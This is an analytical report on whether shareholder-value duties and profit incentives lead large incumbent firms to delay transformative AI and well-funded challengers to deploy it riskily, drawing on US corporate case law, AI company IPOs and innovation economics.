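# Profit, shareholder duty and the deployment of transformative AI: why large firms may hold back and smaller firms may gamble

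## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and nearly all of them depend on investors who want a return. Whether each company deploys such a system, how soon and how carefully, may therefore depend on what it already earns. A large company might hold back a technology that would destroy its profitable business. A smaller company with plenty of investors' money and no existing business to protect might rush to release the same technology and hope that nothing goes wrong.

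The argument has five premises:

1. The law binds directors, or investors press them, to pursue shareholder value, meaning the worth of the company's shares.
2. Transformative AI would cost an established firm more existing profit than it would bring in.
3. Such a firm therefore slows the technology down or suppresses it.
4. A smaller, well-financed firm has little to lose and much to gain, so it deploys the technology even when the gamble is bad for society.
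5. The smaller firms therefore set the pace for everyone, and the level of risk.

In this report, an incumbent is a firm with large profits from an existing product that the new technology could displace. A challenger has little or no such profit to lose, however much money it has raised. Suppression means keeping a workable technology off the market by shelving it, buying it to shut it down, or blocking a rival's access. Holding back includes suppression, as well as delays and releases to a few chosen users.

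The argument is odd in that the same motive, raising shareholder value, makes an incumbent too slow to deploy useful AI and a challenger too quick to deploy dangerous AI. A gamble is bad for society when its expected harm to everyone outweighs its expected benefit, but a firm that looks only to its own shares has reason to count only the harm and benefit that reach it.

Premise 2 is a strong claim. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 billion a year from an old product, and a new AI product would earn $12 billion but wipe out the old one. Releasing it would leave the incumbent $2 billion ahead, while a challenger with the same product would gain the full $12 billion. Economists call the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect. But $2 billion is still a reason to go ahead. For premise 2 to hold, the new product has to earn less than the $10 billion it destroys, and the incumbent has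 to be able to keep that $10 billion by holding back, which it can't do if a rival is about to release the same product.

The step to premise 5 also has a gap. Challengers set the pace only if they can build systems about as capable as the incumbents' and the incumbents do not speed up in response.

### Who gets paid, and in what order

A share is a portion of the ownership of a company. Its holder gains when the share price rises or when the company pays out some of its profit, and can usually vote on who sits on the board of directors, which appoints and oversees the chief executive. Shareholders have no claim to a fixed sum. They get what is left after the company has met the fixed claims of lenders, suppliers, employees and people who have won damages in court.

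For example, a company might have assets worth $100 million and owe $60 million. If it closed tomorrow, the shareholders would divide $40 million. If the assets grew to $150 million, the shareholders would divide $90 million, while the lenders would still get $60 million. If the assets shrank to $30 million, the shareholders would get nothing and the lenders would be $30 million short. The shareholders would not have to cover that shortfall because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

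Shareholders accept being paid last because they keep everything left after the fixed claims are paid. This is also the usual justification for running a company in their interest, since they gain or lose when a decision makes a healthy company slightly richer or poorer. The justification weakens as the possible losses grow beyond what the company owns, because other people bear the excess. An accident with a very capable AI system could cause losses that large, so premise 4 has some force even before anyone examines a particular firm.

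Premise 1 depends largely on the words "or investors press them", because courts leave directors a good deal of room. Shareholders can vote directors out, or sell and drive the price down, and many managers hold shares themselves. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a consultancy's advice to business customers, predicted before the listing that going public would make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, choose between its plans for innovation, perhaps at a loss, and results for public investors. Forrester also expected the company to put the cost of its coding tool ahead of greater capability in the near term. Investors who want profit soon may want a company to spend less on the frontier, so pressure for shareholder value does not always push toward faster development.

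### Private funding and stock-market listings

A young company that needs more money than it earns can sell new shares privately. Venture funding is money from investors who buy such shares knowing that many young companies will fail, and who count on a few very large successes to make up for the losses. It comes in rounds, each of which sets a price per share. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The investors in that round therefore got a little under 7 percent of the company. Anthropic had the $65 billion to spend, plus whatever was left from before, rather than the full $965 billion.

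A listing lets the public buy a company's shares. The first public sale is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had taken the first step, submitting a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, which had to finish its review before any sale. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares. The company was selling about 956 million of these, for roughly $79 billion before fees, and existing holders were selling the other 24 million or so and would keep the proceeds. Anyone could buy the shares on the Nasdaq exchange from the next day, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97.

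The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes that figure as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. If those shares are counted, the public bought only about one share in twenty. The listing therefore changed who could own part of Anthropic and who would watch its quarterly results much more than it changed who was in charge.

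### Developing, using and releasing

People often speak of a company "deploying" AI without distinguishing between development, internal use and release, which can happen years apart. Developing a model means training and testing it. The company can then use the model internally to write software, run research or improve an existing product, without any customer knowing that the model exists. Releasing it means giving outsiders access through an app, through a connection for other firms' software, or by publishing the model's files for anyone to run. In this report, "deployment" covers both internal use and release, with the type specified each time.

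The difference matters for premise 3. An incumbent worried about its old product has a reason not to release a model that competes with it. That worry gives the firm no reason to stop development, and it may have a strong reason to use the model internally, where it could cut costs or improve the old product. A firm that looks idle from outside may therefore still be developing and using AI. An unreleased model that can act on a company's own computer systems can also do damage there, and a society that watches only product launches will miss it.

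### Three motives that look the same from outside

Suppose a company finishes a model, then releases nothing for a year. It may be protecting the profit on an older product, or it may believe the model would hurt people. It may also be avoiding liability or embarrassment, because its lawyers have warned that the model will defame someone, reproduce copyrighted text or produce embarrassing output for a journalist. In that case, the company cares about a harm mainly if somebody could trace it back to the company.

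A delay supports premise 3 only if the company's motive is to protect existing profit. A delay motivated by fear of harm is not evidence that incumbents suppress technology for money, even if the company is very large and benefits financially from the delay.

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives for withholding a system, but they can ask what would lead it to release the system. A company that is protecting profit should release once a rival releases something similar, since it will lose the old profit anyway. A company that fears harm has less reason to follow, because two dangerous systems are normally worse than one. It may still follow in good conscience if it thinks its version is safer or the rival has already done the damage, so a hasty release after a rival's only suggests a profit motive. A company that fears lawsuits or ridicule should be more willing to release when somebody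 else takes the blame, for instance a partner that releases the system under its own name.

Internal use is another clue to why a company is withholding a model. If the company runs the model all day on its own work, it can hardly be worried that the model will go wrong by itself, though it may still be worried about what customers would do with it.

Companies' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because caution is the most flattering explanation a firm of any size can give. Firms also have mixed motives. Inquisitr reported that in Anthropic's video for prospective investors, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company must manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and operating a viable business. He may well mean all of it, but a delay at Anthropic would still raise the same questions as a delay at Google.

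### The firms, and what "smaller" means

This report refers to seven companies throughout. A listed company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. For Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, the table gives trading data of 21 November 2026 from a Russian news report, *Nvidia покинула топ-3 самых крупных компаний* (Николаев, 2026). For Meta and for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, it gives only bounds. These come from a Taiwanese broadcaster's ranking two days earlier, *全球50大企業洗牌！輝達遭微軟超車跌第3 台積電被這家擠下退居第7* (三立新聞網, 2026), which put the chipmaker TSMC seventh in the world at $1.86 trillion. SpaceX had just overtaken TSMC, so it was worth more than that, and Meta was not among the six companies above TSMC, so it was worth less. The OpenAI figure is the valuation in a funding round described in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T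 valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The Anthropic figure is the company's value at its listing price, from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

| Firm | Value and date (2026) | Main source of profit | Ownership | Value from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.60 trillion, 21 Nov | Business software and cloud computing | Listed, widely held | Николаев |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.25 trillion, 21 Nov | Advertising, above all in search | Listed; founders hold most votes | Николаев |
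| Amazon | $2.67 trillion, 21 Nov | Cloud computing, then retail | Listed, no controlling holder | Николаев |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Above $1.86 trillion, 19 Nov | Satellite internet | Listed in June; Elon Musk has control | 三立新聞網 |
| Meta | Below $1.86 trillion, 19 Nov | Targeted advertising | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | 三立新聞網 |
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion, 18 Nov | None yet; sells access to Claude | Listed in November; public benefit corporation | Oreskovic |
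| OpenAI | About $1.25 trillion, early Nov | No older business; sells ChatGPT and access to its models | Private; a nonprofit foundation has control | Deutscher |

The ownership column is relevant to premise 1. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders of Alphabet or Meta. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and a trust with no financial stake in it can gain the power to elect most of its board.

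Even the "smaller" firms in this argument are very large by market value. The least valuable firm in the table is worth more than seven times the roughly $164 billion a company needed to enter PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026) at the end of March 2026. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth more than half as much as Amazon. But Amazon made a profit of $77.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while Anthropic, by Stan's account of its prospectus, had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $104 billion in the first nine months, much of it through a one-off charge. Despite its value, Anthropic is a challenger when firms are compared by the profit they stand to lose from new technology, and the first half of the argument, about incumbents, depends on that profit.

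The second half is less clear, because "little to lose" can mean two things. A firm may have little existing profit for a new product to displace, or it may have little value of any kind for a disaster to destroy. A start-up with a few hundred million dollars fits both descriptions. Anthropic and OpenAI fit only the first, because investors' holdings in each are worth more than a trillion dollars in expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out. SpaceX can behave like a challenger in AI because a chatbot will not displace its satellite business, but it has a great deal that a court could take. Among the incumbents, Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each gains something when a challenger's product succeeds, even if its own product loses some business.

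Size also does not protect an incumbent that waits. In 2026 Microsoft's shares fell by about 17 percent, cutting its value by some $613 billion. In *Big tech stocks lose billions as AI spending fears hit valuations*, Dogra and Murugaboopathy linked the fall to worries about the company's own AI business and to competition from Google's Gemini and from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. By 21 November Microsoft had roughly regained its earlier value, so investors may have overreacted. But if they were right to fear other firms' products, Microsoft could not have removed that fear by keeping its own AI off the market.

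## Whether the duty to shareholders requires a company to deploy

In debates about AI safety, people sometimes argue that a listed company may be legally required to release a profitable model. Suppose Microsoft spent billions of dollars on a model and then withheld it to protect the public, beyond what its own risk of being sued would justify. According to this argument, its directors would be giving away shareholders' money and so breaching their fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the corporation and its shareholders. If this is right, premise 1 holds as a matter of law, and shareholders could sue to enforce it.

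In more than a century, American judges have rarely punished companies for turning down profit. The duty to shareholders is mostly a matter of state law. Delaware's law matters most because most large US companies are incorporated there, though Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas.

### Cars, baseball and classified ads

In the year to July 1916 the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in profit, and it held more than $52 million in cash. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, announced an end to special dividends. He cut the price of the car from $440 to $360 and planned to put the profits into a large expansion. He told the press that his ambition was "to employ still more men; to spread the benefits of this industrial system". John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Their suit led to *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the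 case usually cited for a duty to maximise profit, in which the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

The ruling itself was more modest. The trial court had ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million and blocked the expansion, according to the edited reprint in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Payment of Dividends* (2016). The higher court upheld the dividend but let Ford expand and keep his prices low, remarking that judges "are not business experts" and could not foresee how the larger business would turn out. The law professor Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark. Ford also had an ordinary business reason for hoarding money, as Roe (2021) points out, because he was running a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for his new River Rouge factory. He got into trouble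 partly because he preferred to talk about benefiting others instead of giving that reason.

In the second case, William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued to make the baseball club install floodlights, according to a history by the Illinois Courts. By 1966 every other major-league club played home games at night, when more people could come. The Cubs had lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965, and Shlensky blamed thin crowds. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80 percent of the shares, had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would make money. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood.

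In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court dismissed the suit before trial. The judges would not interfere without something at least close to fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. They supplied business reasons for Wrigley's position themselves, suggesting that a run-down neighbourhood might keep customers away and lower the value of the ballpark. They added that directors need not copy other companies, even when their own is losing money. Wrigley Field had no night games for another twenty years, until August 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Do Not Go Gentle Into That Good Night*).

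The ruling is limited because Shlensky had not alleged that night games would leave the Cubs better off after all the extra costs, so the judges did not have to decide whether a club could turn down a certain profit. But a shareholder who wanted to force a company to release an AI model would face the same difficulty, because he would have to show that the release would be profitable after computing costs, lawsuits, and any damage to the company's reputation.

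Directors did lose in the Delaware case *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that carried most classified ads for free. eBay bought 28.4 percent of it in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In response, Newmark and Buckmaster changed how the company elected its board, so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat, and issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent. They also adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which lets existing shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if an unwanted buyer acquires too many. They said the plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs.

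The judge let the first measure stand and cancelled the other two, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He admired the founders' wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit company, accepted millions from eBay and openly wanted a policy that did not maximise the company's value. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote, meaning that directors must promote the company's value for its shareholders.

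That sentence supports the view that the law compels deployment, but the result offers less support, since the court did not order craigslist to start charging for ads. The judge examined the rights plan closely because directors can use such plans to protect their own power. He said that for ordinary business decisions, a court would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a certain corporate culture would eventually help shareholders.

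### What directors owe and what judges check

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware ruling on a suit against Meta's directors, separates the standard of conduct from the standard of review, which makes the cases easier to reconcile. The standard of conduct is what directors are supposed to do. In Delaware, they must seek the highest long-run value of the company for its shareholders, and they may look after customers, workers or the public only as a means to that end. The standard of review is the test a judge applies when someone challenges the directors in court, and it is usually much easier to meet.

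Courts usually apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. The decision stands if any rational business purpose could explain it. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair. Many companies also have charters that spare directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

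Directors do have a duty to maximise value, and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has criticised people who pretend otherwise. But judges let directors decide what will maximise it, and over what period. Laster describes shareholders as having put permanent capital into a company that the law presumes will last for ever, which gives a board ample room to spend another year on testing. Directors may also decide that acting quickly is best in the long run. Laster gives the example of a buggy-whip maker, whose directors would have served the company loyally by selling it to a competitor before cars caught on.

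The rule protects a challenger's board that releases a risky model as readily as an incumbent's board that waits, provided the decision is lawful. Shelving a model to protect advertising income has an obvious business purpose, though it may raise separate issues under competition law. If the board shelves the model to protect the public instead, it has to explain how that helps the company. Premise 1 therefore gives an incumbent no legal reason to deploy a product that would reduce its own profit.

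Directors' discretion does not extend to breaking the law. In Delaware, a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal, even if the shareholders come out ahead. Delaware judges reject the view, held by some economists, that a fine is a price a company should pay whenever the offence earns more. A statute forbidding the release of an untested model would therefore bind the company and, through fiduciary duty, its directors.

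### Selling the company and watching for danger

Directors have much less freedom when they sell the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the board of a cosmetics firm favoured one bidder partly because that bidder promised to support the price of notes the firm had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the board had decided on a cash sale, its job was to get shareholders the best price. The board could look after other groups only while the company was going to continue independently and might benefit from helping them. The board of an AI developer could therefore breach its duty if it sold the company for cash to a careful buyer when a reckless one had offered more. It could still decline to sell. In a later case, *Airgas*, a Delaware court let directors keep a poison pill against a bid they honestly thought too low, although some shareholders wanted to accept it.

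Directors can also be liable for inattention. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referring patients. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that alerts them to serious problems. For years shareholders almost never won on this ground. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only food. In 2021 a lower Delaware court let Boeing shareholders proceed with a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for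 aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company.

Those rulings probably matter more to the directors of an AI developer than *Dodge* does. If a model can help someone make a weapon, or can break into other firms' computers, a board that never asks for safety reports runs a legal risk of its own. But asking is most of what the duty requires. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, such as by making no attempt to monitor or knowingly ignoring warnings, so a board that reads the reports, debates them and still releases the model will usually avoid liability. Any money recovered goes to the company, and people hurt in the accident must bring their own claims.

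Directors can therefore delay a model for a long time, quite possibly for years, if they study the question, have no personal stake in the answer, and honestly believe that waiting serves the company in the long run. That belief is easy to justify in AI, because a disaster could bring lawsuits, bans and the loss of large customers, and a company may earn more over a decade from a reputation for reliability than from a few months' lead. Directors who invent a business reason for a decision they made on other grounds are not acting in good faith. Their position is weakest if they announce that they are sacrificing the company's value for humanity and expect shareholders to accept it. Even then, judges in the cases above ordered a dividend and cancelled some defensive measures, but did not order anyone to launch a product.

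### Pressure from outside the courtroom

The shareholder-value norm, the expectation that managers should raise the value of the company's shares, is broader than the legal duty and has changed much more over time. In 1932 the law professor Merrick Dodd conceded that directors were legally bound to serve shareholders, but hoped that public opinion would push companies toward social service. By 1954 Adolf Berle, his opponent in that debate, agreed that this had happened, as leading executives now spoke of their companies as citizens with duties to the community. Laster stresses that the law had not changed. If managers could behave so differently under the same legal duty, something else must account for much of the pressure they feel today.

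Executives and directors who hold shares in their company lose money when a delay depresses the share price, whether or not anyone could sue them. Meta gives its executives large grants of shares, and at the time of the suit it required outside directors to hold at least $750,000 worth and directors who were also employees to hold at least $4 million. An activist investor may also buy a stake and campaign to change the company's policy or replace its directors. If the price falls far enough, a bidder may try to buy the whole company and install new management. A takeover is unlikely for a company worth $3 trillion, because hardly anyone could afford it.

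A company that spends more than it earns has a more immediate problem, because it must keep raising money from investors. In *AI companies are just companies*, a Financial Times column of April 2026, Robert Armstrong argues that this need will lead AI companies to maximise returns up to the limits of the law. When that conflicts with their stated principles, he writes, "profit will win every time". OpenAI, he notes, had raised $122 billion in a single round the month before. In his view, investors who put in such sums want a high return and know that the industry will soon need more money, so they will push aside executives who are too cautious. If Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Sam Altman of OpenAI strikes a balance between safety and competition that investors dislike, Armstrong expects him to lose his job. He accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to avoid harm, but thinks this makes no difference.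 He proposes making companies liable for the damage they cause, so that investors have a financial stake in safety.

Armstrong's newspaper column makes the pressure from investors believable, but it doesn't show that the pressure wins "every time". He names no AI chief executive whom investors removed for being careful. His evidence is that investors are jumpy enough for a report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for sales and users to move the whole Nasdaq market.

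The main reply is that investors cannot remove someone who controls the votes. Levine (2026), in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, observes that the founders of AI companies value control highly, partly because they believe the technology is dangerous and do not trust outside shareholders with it. He quotes Elon Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army" if shareholders might remove him on the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how to vote. When McRitchie sued, Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6 percent of Meta by value, but his shares carried most of the votes. Google's founders and Musk have similar control, but no one at Microsoft or Amazon does.

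Voting control protects a founder from pressure by other shareholders, but it doesn't make him careful. The complaint in the Meta case alleged that Zuckerberg had used his control to put user engagement ahead of safety, and that he had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced anger on the site because they would also have reduced engagement. (The judge had to assume these allegations were true at that stage, and they were never tested at trial.) A founder with voting control also still needs money for computing power. Alphabet and Meta can cover much of their spending from advertising profits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable profits to draw on. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest for the challengers, which is roughly what premise 4 needs. An incumbent with large profits and a secure founder can ignore impatient investors for quite a while, whether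 its reason for waiting is good or bad.

### Whose value counts

So far "shareholder value" has meant the value of one company's shares, but most shareholders own many other things. In June 2023 institutions such as pension and index funds held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and such investors gain little if Meta profits by damaging the rest of the economy. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, based a lawsuit on this point. He argued that since sensible investors spread their money, a duty to "stockholders" must be a duty to diversified ones, and that Meta's directors had breached it by pursuing engagement regardless of the harm to everyone else. He noted that Meta had cited $5 billion of spending on safety, while in 2021 alone it had spent more than $44 billion buying back its own shares.

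Laster dismissed the suit. He ruled that directors owe their duty to shareholders as holders of the company's shares, not as owners of other companies, as employees or as members of the public. He took the harm seriously but thought regulation was better suited to address it than corporate law, because a company that disliked strict rules in Delaware could move to another state. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can say so in its charter or become a public benefit corporation.

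That does not require directors to ignore effects on society. Laster wrote that they "can and should" consider these effects when they bear on the company's long-run value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, calls the result unsurprising but criticizes the broad wording, which might make boards doubt a freedom they already had.

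Acting in the interests of diversified investors would not always benefit the public. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in several competitors would want them all to produce less and charge more. An investor who owned Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon might welcome slower competition in AI for that reason, and people could mistake the slowdown for caution.

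The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders may care about clean air or other people's safety as well as money. Milton Friedman had held that a company should make as much money as it can and let shareholders spend the proceeds on good causes if they wish. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. They give the example of a retailer that sells high-capacity magazines for guns, which could stop selling them far more easily than its shareholders could use their dividends to prevent the shootings. They propose that shareholders vote on such policies.

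They also see a danger in takeovers. A bidder who plans to run a company less scrupulously can offer a higher price, and each small shareholder may accept, reasoning that their own sale will not decide the outcome. The takeover can then succeed even if every shareholder would have voted for restraint.

### A launch with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 95 percent chance of tripling the company's value and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes every company's shares worthless. If it holds the model back, nothing changes.

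A board that looks only at the company's expected value should launch, because launching is worth 95 percent of $3 trillion, or $2.85 trillion, compared with $1 trillion for not launching. That remains true until the chance of catastrophe reaches two in three. Limited liability stops the shareholders' loss on these shares at zero, so the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. The result would be the same if the 5 percent were the chance of a bankruptcy that hurt nobody else.

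A shareholder with $100,000 in savings might have $2,000 in this company and the rest in other shares. Success would bring her $4,000, and at a 95 percent chance her expected gain is $3,800. Catastrophe would cost her all $100,000, and at a 5 percent chance her expected loss is $5,000, so she would vote against the launch. With $5,000 in the company, her expected gain would be $9,500 and she would vote for it. Her vote changes when the company makes up about 2.6 percent of her savings. It also depends on how the launch affects her other shares. If half the profit came at the expense of other companies she owns, she would narrowly oppose the launch even with $5,000 in the company. If the model made all her other shares 5 percent more valuable, she would favour the launch with only $2,000 in the company.

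A shareholder's welfare also depends on her own survival and other people's, which neither sum includes. If the catastrophe would kill one person in ten, the launch exposes her, her family and everyone else to a 1 in 200 chance of dying, in return for an expected gain to her of $3,800 before she subtracts the risk to her savings. Most people would probably refuse. Somebody with a fatal illness who hoped that the model would find a cure might accept, and a shareholder who cares about strangers has to count the lives the model could save as well as those it could end. A shareholder vote would not settle these differences fairly, because votes go with shares and most of the people at risk own none. At a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, his view would decide the result.

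Delaware's standard of conduct favours the first of these calculations, but the business judgment rule does not hold directors to it. They could refuse to risk a company that is meant to last indefinitely on a single deployment, and a judge would almost certainly not intervene. They could also look for a cheaper way to reduce the danger. Suppose another year of testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent. Counting only the value of its own shares, the company gains from waiting if the delay costs it less than about 4 percent of the $3 trillion it hopes to be worth, which is $120 billion. If the delay would cost more, perhaps because a rival would take the market in the meantime, the same calculation favours launching at once, because it leaves out the lives that further testing might save.

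## When an established firm gains less from a new technology, and when it gains more

If the law leaves a board free to wait, the board still has to work out whether waiting is more profitable. According to premise 2, it is for an incumbent, because transformative AI would cost the firm more existing profit than it would bring in. Economists have debated a milder version of this claim since 1962, and whether it holds depends mostly on what a rival would do while the incumbent waits.

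Suppose an incumbent expects to earn 100 from an old product over the next few years. If it also launched a new product, it would earn 120 in total. If a rival launched the new product instead, the incumbent's profit would fall to 30 and the rival would earn 60.

### The replacement effect

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow compared two inventors, a monopolist whom nobody could challenge and an outsider who sold to a competitive industry. Gilbert's (2006) survey of the theory, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn with the innovation minus the profit without it. The monopolist has a much larger profit to subtract than the outsider, who would earn little or nothing without the innovation.

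In the example, an incumbent that expects no rival gains only 20 from the new product. A newcomer gains 60, even though it would have to share the market. If launching costs 40, only the newcomer launches.

Arrow also separated "drastic" innovations from the rest. An innovation is drastic if the old technology cannot compete even when the innovation's owner charges its most profitable price. Suppose every producer can make a part for $10, and buyers would take 16 parts if they were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. If a new process cuts the cost to $2, the most profitable price is $9. Producers using the old process cannot match that, so the innovation is drastic, and an outside inventor earns $49. If the process cuts the cost only to $8, the most profitable price would be $12, but the old producers can sell at $10, so the inventor has to charge just under $10 and earns about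 $12.

A monopolist that already makes this part at a cost of $10 earns $9. The drastic process would raise its profit to $49, a gain of $40, and the lesser one would raise it to $16, a gain of $7. Each gain is smaller than the outsider's gain from the same process. Arrow proved that this holds in general for cost-cutting processes, provided the inventor has exclusive rights and competitors earn nothing from the old method.

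Incentives are harder to rank for new products, because a monopolist can keep selling the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices. Gilbert concludes that a newcomer has the stronger incentive if the new product makes the old one obsolete, but finds no general rule otherwise. *Product Innovation Incentives* gives a model in which a monopolist gains more than a newcomer competing with the old firm would, as long as the new product is better than the old one. A chatbot offered alongside a search engine, without displacing the advertising on most searches, might be a product of that kind.

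### What a threatened incumbent would pay

Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market, even with a new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent by spending on research, and whoever spends more is certain to get it. The newcomer would spend up to 60. The incumbent now compares the 120 it would earn with the patent to the 30 it would earn if the newcomer got it, so it would spend up to 90 and win. This is pre-emption, which means adopting a technology early to stop a rival from entering with it.

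The incumbent outbids the newcomer because one monopolist earns more than two competitors would earn together (120 against 30 plus 60). This is usually true, because competitors undercut each other's prices. But a newcomer that is much better at using the technology can outbid the incumbent. A rival that would earn 95 from the new product would do so, because the incumbent gains only 90 by winning (120 instead of 30).

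An incumbent is rarely certain that a rival will enter. If the probability of entry is *p*, waiting is worth 100 − 70*p* on average, because the incumbent loses 70 if the rival enters. Launching is worth 120 if it keeps the rival out. The gain from launching is therefore 20 + 70*p*, and a launch cost of 40 is worth paying only if *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent.

Suppose, as premise 2 states, that the new product destroys more profit than it creates, leaving the incumbent with 90 instead of 120. The gain from launching, before launch costs, is then 70*p* − 10. If launching costs nothing, the incumbent should launch once the chance of entry passes 1/7. If it costs 40, the incumbent should launch once the chance passes 5/7. Premise 2 can therefore be true while premise 3, that the incumbent slows or suppresses the technology, is false.

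These thresholds assume that the firm must launch now or never. A firm that can choose when to launch may have to act on a weaker threat. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht study an incumbent that does not know how much its challenger would have to spend. Even a small probability that the challenger will move first can push the incumbent to invest earlier than it would like, at the point where it is indifferent between investing and losing the race. A large company that hears rumours about a start-up's next model may be in this position.

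Pre-emption also depends on assumptions that fit AI badly. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the loser could not buy or license the technology from the winner. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that if patents can change hands, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. In the example, a newcomer with the patent would accept anything above 60 and the incumbent would pay up to 90, so both would gain from a sale at a price in between. An incumbent with a weak research department may therefore do better by paying a challenger than by racing it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it access to a challenger's models in roughly this way. However, a buyer can also acquire a technology to shut it down.

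Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the patent shuts everyone else out. No AI company has a patent that stops others from building a capable model. Suppose that launching costs 40 and that each firm earns 45 before that cost if both launch. The rival still makes a profit of 5, so it enters whatever the incumbent does. Launching then raises the incumbent's earnings from 30 to 45, a gain of 15, which is less than the launch cost. If fiercer competition left each firm with only 35, a rival that saw the incumbent launch first would lose 5 by entering, so it would stay out. Pre-emption can work without a patent in that case, but only against a rival that has not yet spent its money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already spent theirs.

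### Research that may not succeed

In research, unlike in an auction, the firm that spends the most may still find nothing. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum built a model in which spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month but never guarantees it. The discovery is drastic, which in the running example means that whichever firm makes it earns the full 120 and the loser keeps nothing.

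In an auction for such a prize, the two firms would bid the same. But in Reinganum's race the incumbent invests less than the newcomer, because it keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds. Extra research might win the incumbent a prize its rival would have taken, but it might also only end that old profit sooner. The newcomer has no old profit to lose, so it wants the discovery as soon as possible. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) concludes that the incumbent will win the patent less than half the time, and that permanent monopolies are much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's result implied.

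Her result restores the replacement effect for drastic innovations and some, but not all, lesser ones. Gilbert reports that if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget first. Outsiders keep joining until they can no longer expect to profit. The incumbent's old profit will then end at about the same time whatever it does, so it may as well try to win the race.

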